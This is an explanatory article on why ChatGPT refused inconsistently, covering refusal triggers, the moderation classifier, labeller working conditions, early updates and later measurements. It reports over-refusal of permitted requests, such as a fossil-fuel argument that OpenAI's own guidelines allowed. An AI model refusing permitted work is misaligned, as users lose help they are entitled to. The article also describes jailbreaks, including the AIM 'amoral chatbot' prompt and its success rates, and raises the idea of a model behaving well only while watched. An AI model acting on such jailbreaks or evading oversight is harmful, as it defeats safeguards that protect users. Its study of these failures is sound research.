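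This may be what happened with the uranium question. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how strongly each one pushed Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse anyway, but only at the 70th on plainly harmless ones. A word's effect evidently depends a lot on the sentence it appears in. ChatGPT was a different model from more than three years earlier, so this is only suggestive.

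How users describe themselves can have a similar effect. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that ChatGPT's likelihood of refusing varied with a user's demographic group, political affiliation and favorite sports team. The researchers cautioned that users don't normally introduce themselves this way and that later versions of ChatGPT might behave differently. Still, a safety policy probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT treated fans of different American football teams differently.

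### Too few examples

Models probably pick up these cues from their training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A trainer might pair a request such as "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" with a refusal. The model then sees the harmless words in the request, as well as "poison", alongside a refusal. The paper calls these harmless words refusal triggers. In the models it examined, the harmless requests that a model rejected were closer to these triggers in its internal representation than the ones it accepted.

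More training examples of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as the dog owner's question about poisonous plants, would help the model tell the two apart. Without dataset sizes from OpenAI, it is impossible to say how thinly ChatGPT's training data covered such questions.

Sparse safety examples can also cause the opposite failure, in which a model answers a request it should refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, pointed out that a model learns from much more, and more varied, text in pre-training than in safety training, so it has many abilities that the safety examples don't cover. If a request uses one of these abilities, the model may understand it and comply without any sign of caution. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation.

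A trainer's refusal of one request might lead the model to refuse a harmless request with similar wording, yet have no effect on a harmful one that looks entirely different. This would explain why ChatGPT refused to write a racist story but wrote discriminatory programs, and why the same user could find it both prudish and reckless within a few minutes.

### Helpful or safe

The other cause Wei and colleagues propose is a conflict between the goals of training. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but when they don't, the wording of a request can determine which one the model follows. The conflict may have been stronger in ChatGPT because OpenAI's training data included older InstructGPT examples, whose labellers had put helpfulness first.

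A small calculation shows why this would make borderline requests so unstable. Suppose each request has a score for how strongly the model leans towards refusal, and the formula for the reward model's preferences also turns this score into a probability of refusal. The model would refuse a request with a score of 0 half the time, and a slight rewording that adds one point would raise the refusal rate to 73%. For a plainly innocent request with a score of −5, the same rewording would raise the rate from 0.7% to 1.8%, which hardly anyone would notice. Rewording and chance both have their largest visible effects where the pulls towards helping and refusing are about equal.

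In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. He found that 89% of requests involving copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. He suggests that developers give models clear examples about self-harm, whereas it is less obvious whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. He sorted the requests into topics by keyword, so the categories are approximate, but the gap is very large.

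Users had been finding rewordings that got past ChatGPT's refusals since its release. Wei and colleagues used each of their two ideas to write new ones, which they tested on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The new rewordings worked better than those already in circulation, which is decent evidence that the two ideas identify real weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence about inconsistent answers to everyday requests, because Wei and colleagues, unlike a person asking for a joke about women, were deliberately seeking harmful output.

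Some causes are also easier for a developer to remove than others. Lowering the temperature makes answers vary less by chance, but it also makes the writing more repetitive. Trainers can add safety examples for the kinds of requests that have too few. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not resolve the conflict between goals, because the conflict comes from what developers train the model to do. They thought larger models might widen the gap in coverage by gaining new abilities faster than developers extend the safety examples.

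### How much wording matters in newer models

Newer models refuse fewer harmless requests, at least of the kinds researchers first used to test them. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 downloadable models on three text-classification tasks, with nine phrasings of the instructions and 15 personas for the model to adopt, such as a Black person or a Muslim person. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B, a later and smaller model, refused 0.1% of the time. Phrasing and persona made less difference in newer models than in older ones.

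By contrast, refusals increased in Google's Gemma models. The first-generation 7-billion-parameter model refused 0.2% of the offensiveness tasks, and the second-generation 9-billion-parameter model refused 13%.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found a similar split between old and new tests. In August 2026, Jordan sent six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google several public collections of harmless prompts. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and between 15% and 45% of those in the newer FalseReject. Developers have probably learned to handle the older sort of prompt, and FalseReject contains harder ones. Whether all its prompts are harmless is partly a matter of judgement.

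In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a collection to test whether a model treats two versions of the same request alike, which neither earlier collection shows directly. They started from 2,000 harmless prompts and generated five paraphrases of each, keeping about 10,000 prompts in all. They set the temperature to zero to remove most of the effect of chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind the early ChatGPT, refused 6.3% of the prompts. Among later OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini refused 3.8%, and the still later o3 refused 8.2%.

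For each refused prompt, researchers found the most similar prompts that the model had accepted and computed a "confusion" score from how differently the model processed the refused and accepted prompts. About 41% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals scored above the threshold for severe confusion, compared with 30% for o3 and 6% for GPT-4o mini. A later model can therefore refuse more often than an earlier one but do so more consistently.

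These scores call for some caution because the test for whether a paraphrase had kept its meaning was fairly loose, and the score combines several internal signals rather than counting reversed decisions. Anonto and colleagues also identified refusals by looking for expressions such as "sorry" and "can't", as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did. Jordan found that this kind of method can overcount or undercount refusals. It put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 33%, while two judge models that read the whole replies put it at 21%, because GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the method gave 7% and the judges found 11.5%.

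Refusal rates vary most with how a user frames a request. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four leading models to write misleading rhetorical responses to 80 claims, from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat". He used seven framings, which varied the user's apparent role and purpose, and collected five replies for each combination. GPT-5.5's refusal rate ranged from 0% under one framing to 100% under another, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.6% to 85%. The claim itself made much less difference, with the average refusal rate varying by only 11 points across the 80 claims. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly ever refused under any framing.

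Kanke's results show that these models respond strongly to how a user presents a request. Some of that response is reasonable, because one framing openly stated an intention to manipulate people, which is relevant to how a model should answer. The results don't show how much of the response is unreasonable.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of meaning and wording. Several small models refused requests concerning criminal cases more often when a statement of legal authority, such as a lawyer's role, came first. The researchers then reworded the statement while keeping its meaning. Out of 200 requests, Llama's refusals with the lawyer's statement differed by one between the two versions, while those of another model, Apertus, rose from 34 to 57. In both models, the claim of authority still raised refusals well above the level without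 it, so its content mattered more than its phrasing, though the phrasing also mattered for Apertus.

Even the order of two options can affect a model's choices. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a sure number of game tokens or a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and found the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Swapping the order of the options shifted that amount by nearly one token for Claude Opus 5, but not at all for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. They also found that OpenAI's models had generally become more stable with each generation. The test measured choices between bets, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

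Repeating a prompt still changes some answers, too. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and sent each one four more times. Between 2% and 15% of the prompts, depending on the model, then got a mix of refusals and answers. These figures changed a great deal with how borderline replies were treated, so they show only the rough size of the effect.

Jordan also found that about half of Claude Opus 5's refusals, 794 of 1,584 across all the collections of prompts, came from a separate classifier that stopped the request before or during the reply. Rewording a request to such a system may change the classifier's decision rather than the model's.

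## The separate content filter and its on-screen warnings

OpenAI used a separate classifier, the Moderation API, to "warn or block" some content in ChatGPT. The classifier was older than the chatbot. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI announced it on 10 August 2022 in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, under the name "Moderation endpoint". Developers who built products on OpenAI's models could use it for free to check the text those models produced. One customer, Inworld, used it to keep its AI-based virtual characters appropriate for their audiences.

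### Categories, scores and thresholds

On 20 December 2022, the British opinion site UnHerd (2022) listed the seven categories in which the endpoint scored text: hate, threatening hate, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, and graphic violence. OpenAI had also trained the classifier on an eighth, harassment, but was still improving that category and had not released it.

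Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the endpoint flags a text when a score passes the threshold for its category. If the threshold for violence were 0.5, the endpoint would flag a message that scored 0.7 but not one that scored 0.4. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

The definitions came from a technical paper by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which explained how they had built the classifier. The definitions allowed sex education, neutral statements about a group, and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. They made less allowance for fiction, counting "I will kill you" as violence, although the researchers acknowledged that it might be acceptable in a story.

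Brian Chau, who wrote the UnHerd article, blamed the filter for ChatGPT's unwillingness to state some politically awkward facts. He expected the filter to treat survey statistics about groups as hate. OpenAI's definitions did not require this, though the classifier could still have flagged such statistics by mistake. If ChatGPT declined in its own words, its training was the more likely cause.

### Training the classifier

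Harmful text is rare, which makes it hard to train a classifier to recognise it. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or about four and two in every 10,000.

OpenAI dealt with this through active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large batch of text from OpenAI's customers, and labellers then received a mixture of random samples, samples with high scores, and samples with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In one experiment the classifier scored 500,000 samples in each of three rounds, and labellers received about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the samples chosen this way were undesirable in some respect, compared with 3.4% of random ones, and hateful threats appeared 22 times as often as in random samples.

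The classifier was a small GPT model. OpenAI replaced its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with eight small networks that each score one category.

Among other errors, one early version of the classifier labeled "black women." as hateful with high confidence, presumably because its training data so often paired those words with abuse. To fix this, the researchers added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, many of which filled in templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled an example hateful if the subject was a real group, such as Latinos, and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. The contrast was meant to teach the classifier that a group's name and an insult might be hateful together, though neither is hateful alone.

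The researchers measured the effect of adding training data by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision, the share of flags that are right, against recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier finds, as the threshold for flagging changes. A perfect classifier scores 1. For hate, the synthetic examples raised the AUPRC from 0.417 to 0.551. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real customer text raised it to 0.843, so the real text helped much more than the synthetic examples.

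Markov and colleagues also compared their classifier with Perspective, an established toxic-comment detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. On OpenAI's own public test set, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 for hate and Perspective 0.69, but the labels follow OpenAI's definitions, which favours its classifier. Perspective did better on most of Jigsaw's categories. On two outside collections of hate speech, which make a fairer test, OpenAI's classifier scored slightly higher (0.65 to 0.60, and 0.91 to 0.88).

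OpenAI's paper on the filter also lists weaknesses. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English. The word "gay" could raise a text's hate score, and the word "her" could raise its sexual score. Synthetic training examples had not fully fixed this.

### The labellers in Kenya

People had to read the harmful examples before a classifier could learn from them. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (TIME, 18 January) that, starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs workers in Kenya. About three dozen people there labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

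According to payslips and documents Perrigo reviewed, the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI agreed in its contracts to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse and called the experience "torture". They said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Three said managers expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift.

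Sama disputed much of this. It said that the expected number was 70 passages, that pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that workers could see therapists individually at any time. It said the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it eventually built into ChatGPT, and to its efforts to remove such content from training data. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that one-to-one counselling was available and that workers could opt out without penalty.

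OpenAI did not name the tool, but it was very probably the moderation classifier or a forerunner of it, since the purpose and dates fit. Markov and colleagues, who did not name their data vendors, wrote in their paper that counsellors vetted all the annotators beforehand, and that annotators had access to mental health resources and could withdraw at any time. Their description is hard to reconcile with what the four workers told Perrigo, unless it covered other people or recorded what vendors had promised.

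Sama cancelled the labelling work in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate pilot in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI said that it had never wanted the illegal images and blamed a miscommunication. Most of the labellers moved to worse-paid projects and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

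Perrigo's report attracted attention mainly for the workers' low pay and distress, but it also shows how uncertain some of the labels were. One worker, reading a story in which a rape victim's consent became ambiguous, asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. Markov and colleagues themselves warned that imprecise instructions make labellers rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels confuse the classifier.

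### What users saw

The warning users quoted most often began "This content may violate our content policy". MiniTool's *ChatGPT this content may violate our content policy* reproduces the rest of the message, which invited anyone who thought the warning was an error to submit feedback, which would "aid our research in this area". Other versions referred to "usage policies".

ChatGPT's milder warnings were orange and flagged the text, while a red warning could mean that the text had been removed. Penn Engineering, part of the University of Pennsylvania, reported that when researchers gave ChatGPT the synopsis of a *Game of Thrones* episode and asked for a script, a red warning appeared in place of the script. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user said that ChatGPT wrote an email they had requested about a survey deadline, then deleted it and showed a policy message.

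A reply can vanish after it appears because the filter may check it only after the model has finished writing it. OpenAI's programming interface still works in this order, so when a developer's product displays a reply word by word, the moderation scores arrive after the last word.

The filter also flagged serious work. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, got the content policy warning when it used ChatGPT to summarise a Russian television broadcast. In its post *ChatGPT Experiments*, the project worried that even such a simple task might put a user's access to OpenAI's services at risk.

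Asking ChatGPT to explain a flag did not help, because a separate classifier had made the decision. The forum post *Content Policy Flagging is getting out of hand* describes a red warning on a scene in which students in a cafeteria react to a parrot. When the user asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot found nothing in the scene that broke any policy. It was probably right, but its answer did not show why the classifier had flagged the scene.

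It is only partly clear which of these warnings existed on launch day. OpenAI's launch post shows that on 30 November 2022 the filter could warn and block, and was part of ChatGPT's interface. Users could dispute its decisions from the start, because the feedback form opened at 8 a.m. Pacific time that day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest Rules*. Neither document gives the warnings' wording or colours, or shows whether each warning had its own link to the form.

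The dated evidence for December 2022 shows the filter in use but no new or reworded warning, though OpenAI could have changed one without announcing it. The flags were certainly visible by early 2023, when *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) included an example of one on an insult to women.

### Why many flags are wrong

Even when a filter is accurate, about half the messages it flags can be harmless. OpenAI did not publish the error rates of ChatGPT's filter, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose users send 10,000 messages and 1% of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

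Suppose the filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful messages and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 95 of its 194 flags, or 49%, are correct. A user who sees a warning is slightly more likely than not to have done nothing wrong, even though the filter handles 99% of harmless messages correctly.

In general, if p is the harmful share of messages, r the share of harmful messages caught and f the share of harmless messages flagged, then

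share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p. The table keeps the same error rates but replaces the 1% with two figures that Markov and colleagues reported for their samples of customer text, 3.4% for any undesirable label and 0.017% for hateful threats.

| Harmful share | Harmful messages in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
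|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 340 | 323 | 97 | 77% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.017% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |

Raising the threshold makes flags more accurate, but the filter misses more harmful messages. If a stricter filter caught 80% of harmful messages and flagged 0.1% of harmless ones, the middle row would have about 90 flags, and 89% of them would be correct. The filter would miss 20 harmful messages instead of five. A company might sensibly use a low threshold for warnings, which are a minor inconvenience to the user, and a high one for deleting text. The orange and red warnings may have worked this way.

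### Rozado's test

The errors were not spread evenly across groups. David Rozado, a researcher at Te Pūkenga, a New Zealand institute of technology, tested the filter in January 2023 and published his results around the start of February. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 derogatory sentences, and put each group's name into all of them. He tested the moderation system directly, so his results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT would have written.

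The filter often treated the same sentence differently depending on its target. Among 78 group names, insults to disabled people, black people and gay people had the highest average hate scores, and insults to Republicans and wealthy people had the lowest. Insults to women ranked 21st and insults to men 51st, and insults to Democrats scored higher than insults to Republicans.

In his captions, Rozado called these figures the likelihood that the filter would flag a sentence, but his charts plot the average score, so a bar at 0.8 does not mean that the filter flagged 80% of the sentences. The average score and the share of sentences flagged would be close only if most scores were near 0 or 1.

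The gaps are too large to be chance, but the target group accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores when comparing women and men, and about 2% when comparing the four party labels. The rest came from differences between the sentences.

Rozado thought the ranking mostly followed a left-leaning view of which groups are vulnerable, but he noted exceptions. The filter gave little protection to the elderly, the poor or people with little education, and it favoured Democrats, whom few people regard as disadvantaged.

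The definition of hate probably explains part of the pattern. OpenAI's current definition covers race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. If the 2022 labellers worked to a similar list, low scores for insults to the wealthy or to Republicans would be correct. But such a list would not explain why scores differed between women and men, since it includes gender, or between the two parties, since it includes neither.

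The training examples are another likely cause. Rozado's sentences closely resemble the "[subject] is selfish" templates, which OpenAI had labelled as hateful when the subject was a real group. If OpenAI filled those templates with some groups more often than others, the classifier would have learned to react more strongly to those groups. Markov and colleagues did not publish a full list. A commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 30, 2023*, a thread on the forum The Motte, guessed that developers had fixed complaints about particular groups without checking the others.

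Rozado's chart gives some evidence that the classifier reacted to words as well as to groups. "Blacks" ranked second and "African Americans" 19th. "Non-disabled" people ranked 23rd, above both whites and Native Americans. Hardly anyone writes abuse about people for not being disabled, so the most likely reason is that the term contains the word "disabled". A deliberate political policy would be unlikely to produce that ranking, but the labels could still have been biased.

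Duggan (2023) reported on the test for the Daily Caller News Foundation on 7 February, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Six months earlier, OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged that such classifiers can produce disproportionate false positives in discussions of groups that are often targets of hate.

Later researchers found similar unevenness in other companies' tools. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) reports that five moderation services were more likely to flag speech wrongly when it concerned identity. They tended to flag text about disability as self-harm or health-related, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania compared seven systems, including OpenAI's endpoint, on 1.3 million statements about some 125 groups, a figure reported by The Independent.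 The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that some systems flagged hate speech that others accepted, and that they disagreed most about particular groups.

### OpenAI's moderation tools in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI still offers the endpoint for free, now using omni-moderation, a model it built from GPT-4o and introduced in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the new model accepts images as well as text and has better-calibrated scores, so a score of 0.8 should now mean close to an 80% chance that the text belongs in the category. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports better accuracy across forty languages, which addresses one of the weaknesses from 2022.

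There are now 13 categories, up from seven. The additions are harassment, threatening harassment, advice on illicit acts, advice on violent illicit acts, stated intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm. Insults to a group outside the protected list, such as chess players, now count as harassment instead of hate. Developers can also request moderation scores along with a reply from GPT-6.2 Astra.

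ChatGPT uses an internal version of the same system. When the system detects a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and may stop the user from sharing the chat or, rarely, ban the account, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Users who receive an email warning about their account can appeal through a link in it.

OpenAI removed the orange warnings in February 2025, according to SUCCESS's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Now Has Fewer Limits and More Freedom* (2025), which cited Laurentia Romaniuk of OpenAI.

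In its developer guide, OpenAI now recommends treating the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. It also warns that the classifier may flag a refusal, because explaining a refusal to help with a weapon still involves discussing the weapon.

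## The updates of December 2022 to February 2023

On 15 December 2022, fifteen days after the launch, OpenAI released a new version of the model behind ChatGPT and told users it was now "less likely to refuse to answer questions". In early December, Sam Altman had said on Twitter that the model would be fine-tuned further and predicted a "significant improvement", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022). The article suggests that OpenAI probably trained the model on feedback from its first two weeks of public use.

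### The release notes

OpenAI published release notes on five dates between the launch and the middle of February.

| Date | Changes to the model | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | Better "general performance"; less likely to refuse to answer questions | Conversation history; an experimental daily message limit |
| 9 January 2023 | Generally better across a wide range of topics; improved factuality | A way to stop a reply while ChatGPT is writing it |
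| 30 January 2023 | Improved factuality and mathematical ability | None listed |
| 9 February 2023 | Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, can choose between the default model and Turbo, a version optimised for speed | None listed |
| 13 February 2023 | Updated "performance" of the free model, to serve more users; Turbo becomes the default for Plus subscribers | Plus goes on sale internationally |

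Only the first note mentions refusals, and it gives no figures and doesn't specify which refusals had become rarer. "Less likely to refuse" could mean that ChatGPT had stopped declining some harmless questions, stopped claiming that it lacked abilities it had, or started answering some harmful requests that it used to turn down.

The later updates could have changed refusals too. One way to make a model more factual is to train it to say more often that it does not know, and OpenAI had warned at launch that such caution makes a model decline questions it can answer. The January updates may therefore have partly reversed the December update. Turbo may also have refused differently, but OpenAI described it only as faster.

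In the December note, OpenAI told users to look for "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" at the bottom of the screen, so users could match a screenshot that included that line to a model version.

### Changes without notice

Users also noticed unannounced changes. One forum user wrote that, within the previous 24 hours, ChatGPT had become much better at withholding illegal advice and that many tricks for getting around its refusals no longer worked. The comment probably dates from December 2022, but the exact day is uncertain. If it was posted in the first days of the month, it describes a tightening that OpenAI never announced, but if it was posted around the 15th, the update that promised fewer refusals also made ChatGPT stricter about crime.

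The best-documented dispute over an unannounced change concerned fossil fuels. Alex Epstein, author of *Fossil Future*, asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument for using more fossil fuels to increase human happiness. On 23 December he tweeted that it now prohibited such arguments, although it used to offer them. A writer at the blog Chicago Boyz sent the same request a couple of days later and got a decent essay on affordability, energy security and the lack of alternatives.

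Chicago Boyz's *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels* reports that its writer tried again in the new year, and this time ChatGPT refused. It gave the same reply Epstein had got, that the argument "goes against scientific consensus and the principles of sustainability". The writer then accepted that ChatGPT could not make the argument and asked what the best one would be if somebody else made it. ChatGPT listed ten points and warned about their drawbacks.

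Fox News reported a similar sequence, in which ChatGPT gave its reporters ten benefits of fossil fuels in December and later changed its response. The Canadian news site Western Standard reported the opposite, with ChatGPT first refusing to write a speech in favour of the oil and gas industry and then reversing its position.

Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported that OpenAI's reviewer guidelines, which the company had updated in December, allowed ChatGPT to provide "an argument for using more fossil fuels". ChatGPT's refusals to make this argument were therefore over-refusals by OpenAI's own rules.

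It is much less clear that OpenAI had changed anything. Epstein's refusal and the blogger's essay both came between 15 December and 9 January, when the release notes list no new model. If changes to the model explained the different replies, OpenAI would have had to loosen it within days of tightening it, and then tighten it again. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT refused this request only some of the time. But Epstein and the blogger got the same refusal weeks apart, so it was probably a common reply, whether or not it was new.

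The complaints about fossil fuels compared one reply with another, but telling a real change from random variation takes many more replies than anyone collected. If an update raised the refusal rate for one request from 30% to 50%, a user would need about 93 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

### How OpenAI changed a refusal

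To change a learned refusal, OpenAI first had to find conversations that had gone wrong. The main account of how it did this is *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an MIT Technology Review article based on interviews with four people who had worked on the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that in the weeks after launch the staff assessed the worst examples people had found and discussed how to fix each one. Some had gone viral on Twitter. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that others came from people who contacted the company quietly.

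Heaven's examples of these failures include songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. A list of the worst outputs will consist almost entirely of things ChatGPT should have refused, and is unlikely to include a refusal to write an essay on oil. Using such a list to choose what to fix therefore tends to make a model stricter.

The feedback contest had a similar emphasis. Under the official rules, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), three employees would pick up to twenty winners, with prizes worth at most $10,000 in total. The rules gave equal weight to how much an entry clarified risks that could arise in ordinary use, how novel it was, and whether it suggested new ways to gather feedback from more people. Entries closed on 31 December and judging ran through January, so the results came too late for the December update, though OpenAI could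 have read entries as they came in.

From 15 December, OpenAI also collected feedback by setting a daily message limit for some users and giving those who reached it more messages in return for feedback on ChatGPT's replies. This must have produced a lot of ratings, but users who wanted to get back to a conversation had little reason to rate carefully.

Careful ratings can also mislead. Suppose 800 of 1,000 refusals are justified, and users press thumbs-down on 30% of those because they are annoyed, and on 50% of the 200 needless ones. OpenAI would receive 340 thumbs-downs, 240 of them for justified refusals. If it trained the model to avoid every refusal that got a thumbs-down, it would mostly be removing justified ones.

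People therefore had to decide what the reply should have been, and OpenAI retrained the model on their examples and rankings. Leike told Heaven that the rankings from a large group of people "got merged into one training run". OpenAI would thus train the model on new examples about crime together with examples about poetry and code, so the new examples could also affect its replies on those subjects.

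The instructions did not fully determine what the raters rewarded. Nobody at OpenAI explicitly taught ChatGPT to begin with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", Leike said, but raters ranked replies with that phrase highly. Agarwal said the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also began to prefer what they considered good practice. She said the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from human preferences. If so, OpenAI could rewrite a guideline and still have to wait to see how raters applied it and how the model then behaved.

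One round of corrections was rarely enough. John Schulman told Patel that a model has trouble fitting even excellent human-written examples, because it may not be capable of producing them. Developers get better results by having the model write replies, having people edit or rate them, and repeating the process. Patel mentioned that the GPT-4 of May 2024 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, which means that people would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to the training done after pre-training, which includes repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting new data.

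OpenAI used adversarial training to teach ChatGPT to resist jailbreaks, which are requests that users design to get past a model's restrictions. One chatbot wrote attacks intended to make another break its rules, and OpenAI added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Agarwal said that jailbreaks found by users went into both the training data and the testing data. A model that passes a test on a jailbreak it was trained on may have learned to recognise only that trick.

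OpenAI could also change ChatGPT's behaviour more quickly, without any retraining, by adjusting the separate filter or rewriting the prompt that it placed ahead of each user's messages. Either change could reach everyone within hours, which would fit the overnight tightening on illegal advice. Users would see only that a request that had worked the day before no longer did.

### Repair after release

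In December 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that training away a model's failures one by one did not amount to controlling it. He suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the public would find, for free, the prompts that made it misbehave, and he expected the company to fix those particular failures.

Alexander's first objection was that the method never eliminates bad outputs entirely. He cited Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. It had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the model's failure rate, and clever prompts could still elicit violence. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again without bringing it to zero.

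The arithmetic supports him if that guess is right. Ten halvings would take 60,000 examples and cut failures by a factor of 1,024. A chatbot that began with one bad reply in 100 would then produce about one in 100,000. But if it wrote ten million replies a day, about 100 of them would still be bad.

His second objection was that fixing one fault can cause another. Trainers want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, but an answer can't always be all three. Penalising unhelpful answers may encourage the model to make things up, and penalising false answers may make it more likely to offend. In one of Alexander's examples, ChatGPT would not acknowledge that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded potentially offensive. He thought careless training could make the model cycle through these faults, although he expected some corrections to make it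 better overall.

The third objection was that a sufficiently capable future model might behave well while its developers were watching and misbehave later, and then no amount of corrected examples would help. Alexander did not think ChatGPT could do this.

OpenAI's developers defended early release by arguing that a laboratory cannot find most failures by itself. "You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it," Schulman told Heaven. OpenAI had tested earlier versions with outside users for months, and its staff and external groups had tried to break the model. In its limited evaluations, ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe than other models. Agarwal added that GPT-3.5, which was already available to software developers, would also produce all the unwanted outputs they found. Leike still thought it "very hard to foresee everything that will actually happen" once people use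 a system.

The developers' examples give this defence mixed support. Agarwal said that jailbreaks had not surprised the team, so OpenAI did not need a public release to learn that they existed, though the public found more of them than the staff had. Politics is a better example, because Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's political views. But he also thought that better decisions when collecting the training data would have lessened the problem.

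OpenAI later acknowledged that failures of this kind are hard to fix. It offered up to $20,000 for reports of security flaws but excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Each new training example changes the odds of many replies, and nobody will check most of them.

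Alexander and the developers disagreed less about ChatGPT than this suggests. He expected that within months or years OpenAI might reach the usual standard of computer security, where determined experts can break a product but almost everyone else uses it as intended. Leike did not expect more either. He hoped to make jailbreaking much harder but was unsure whether it would ever disappear. Alexander and the developers differed mainly over whether the method is safe to rely on for systems where one failure would be disastrous. A good record with a chatbot can't settle that question, because most chatbot failures are mild enough for developers to learn from.

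### Refusals in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the first careful comparison of refusals between dated versions of OpenAI's models. They sent identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a temperature of 0.1 to limit the effect of chance. GPT-4 was the more capable model, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT for paying subscribers on 14 March.

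One set of prompts contained 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers labelled all the replies by hand, then repeated the questions inside AIM, a popular jailbreak that tells a story and asks the model to act as an amoral, unrestricted chatbot. Another set contained 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls.

| Share of questions answered | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
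|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions with AIM | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
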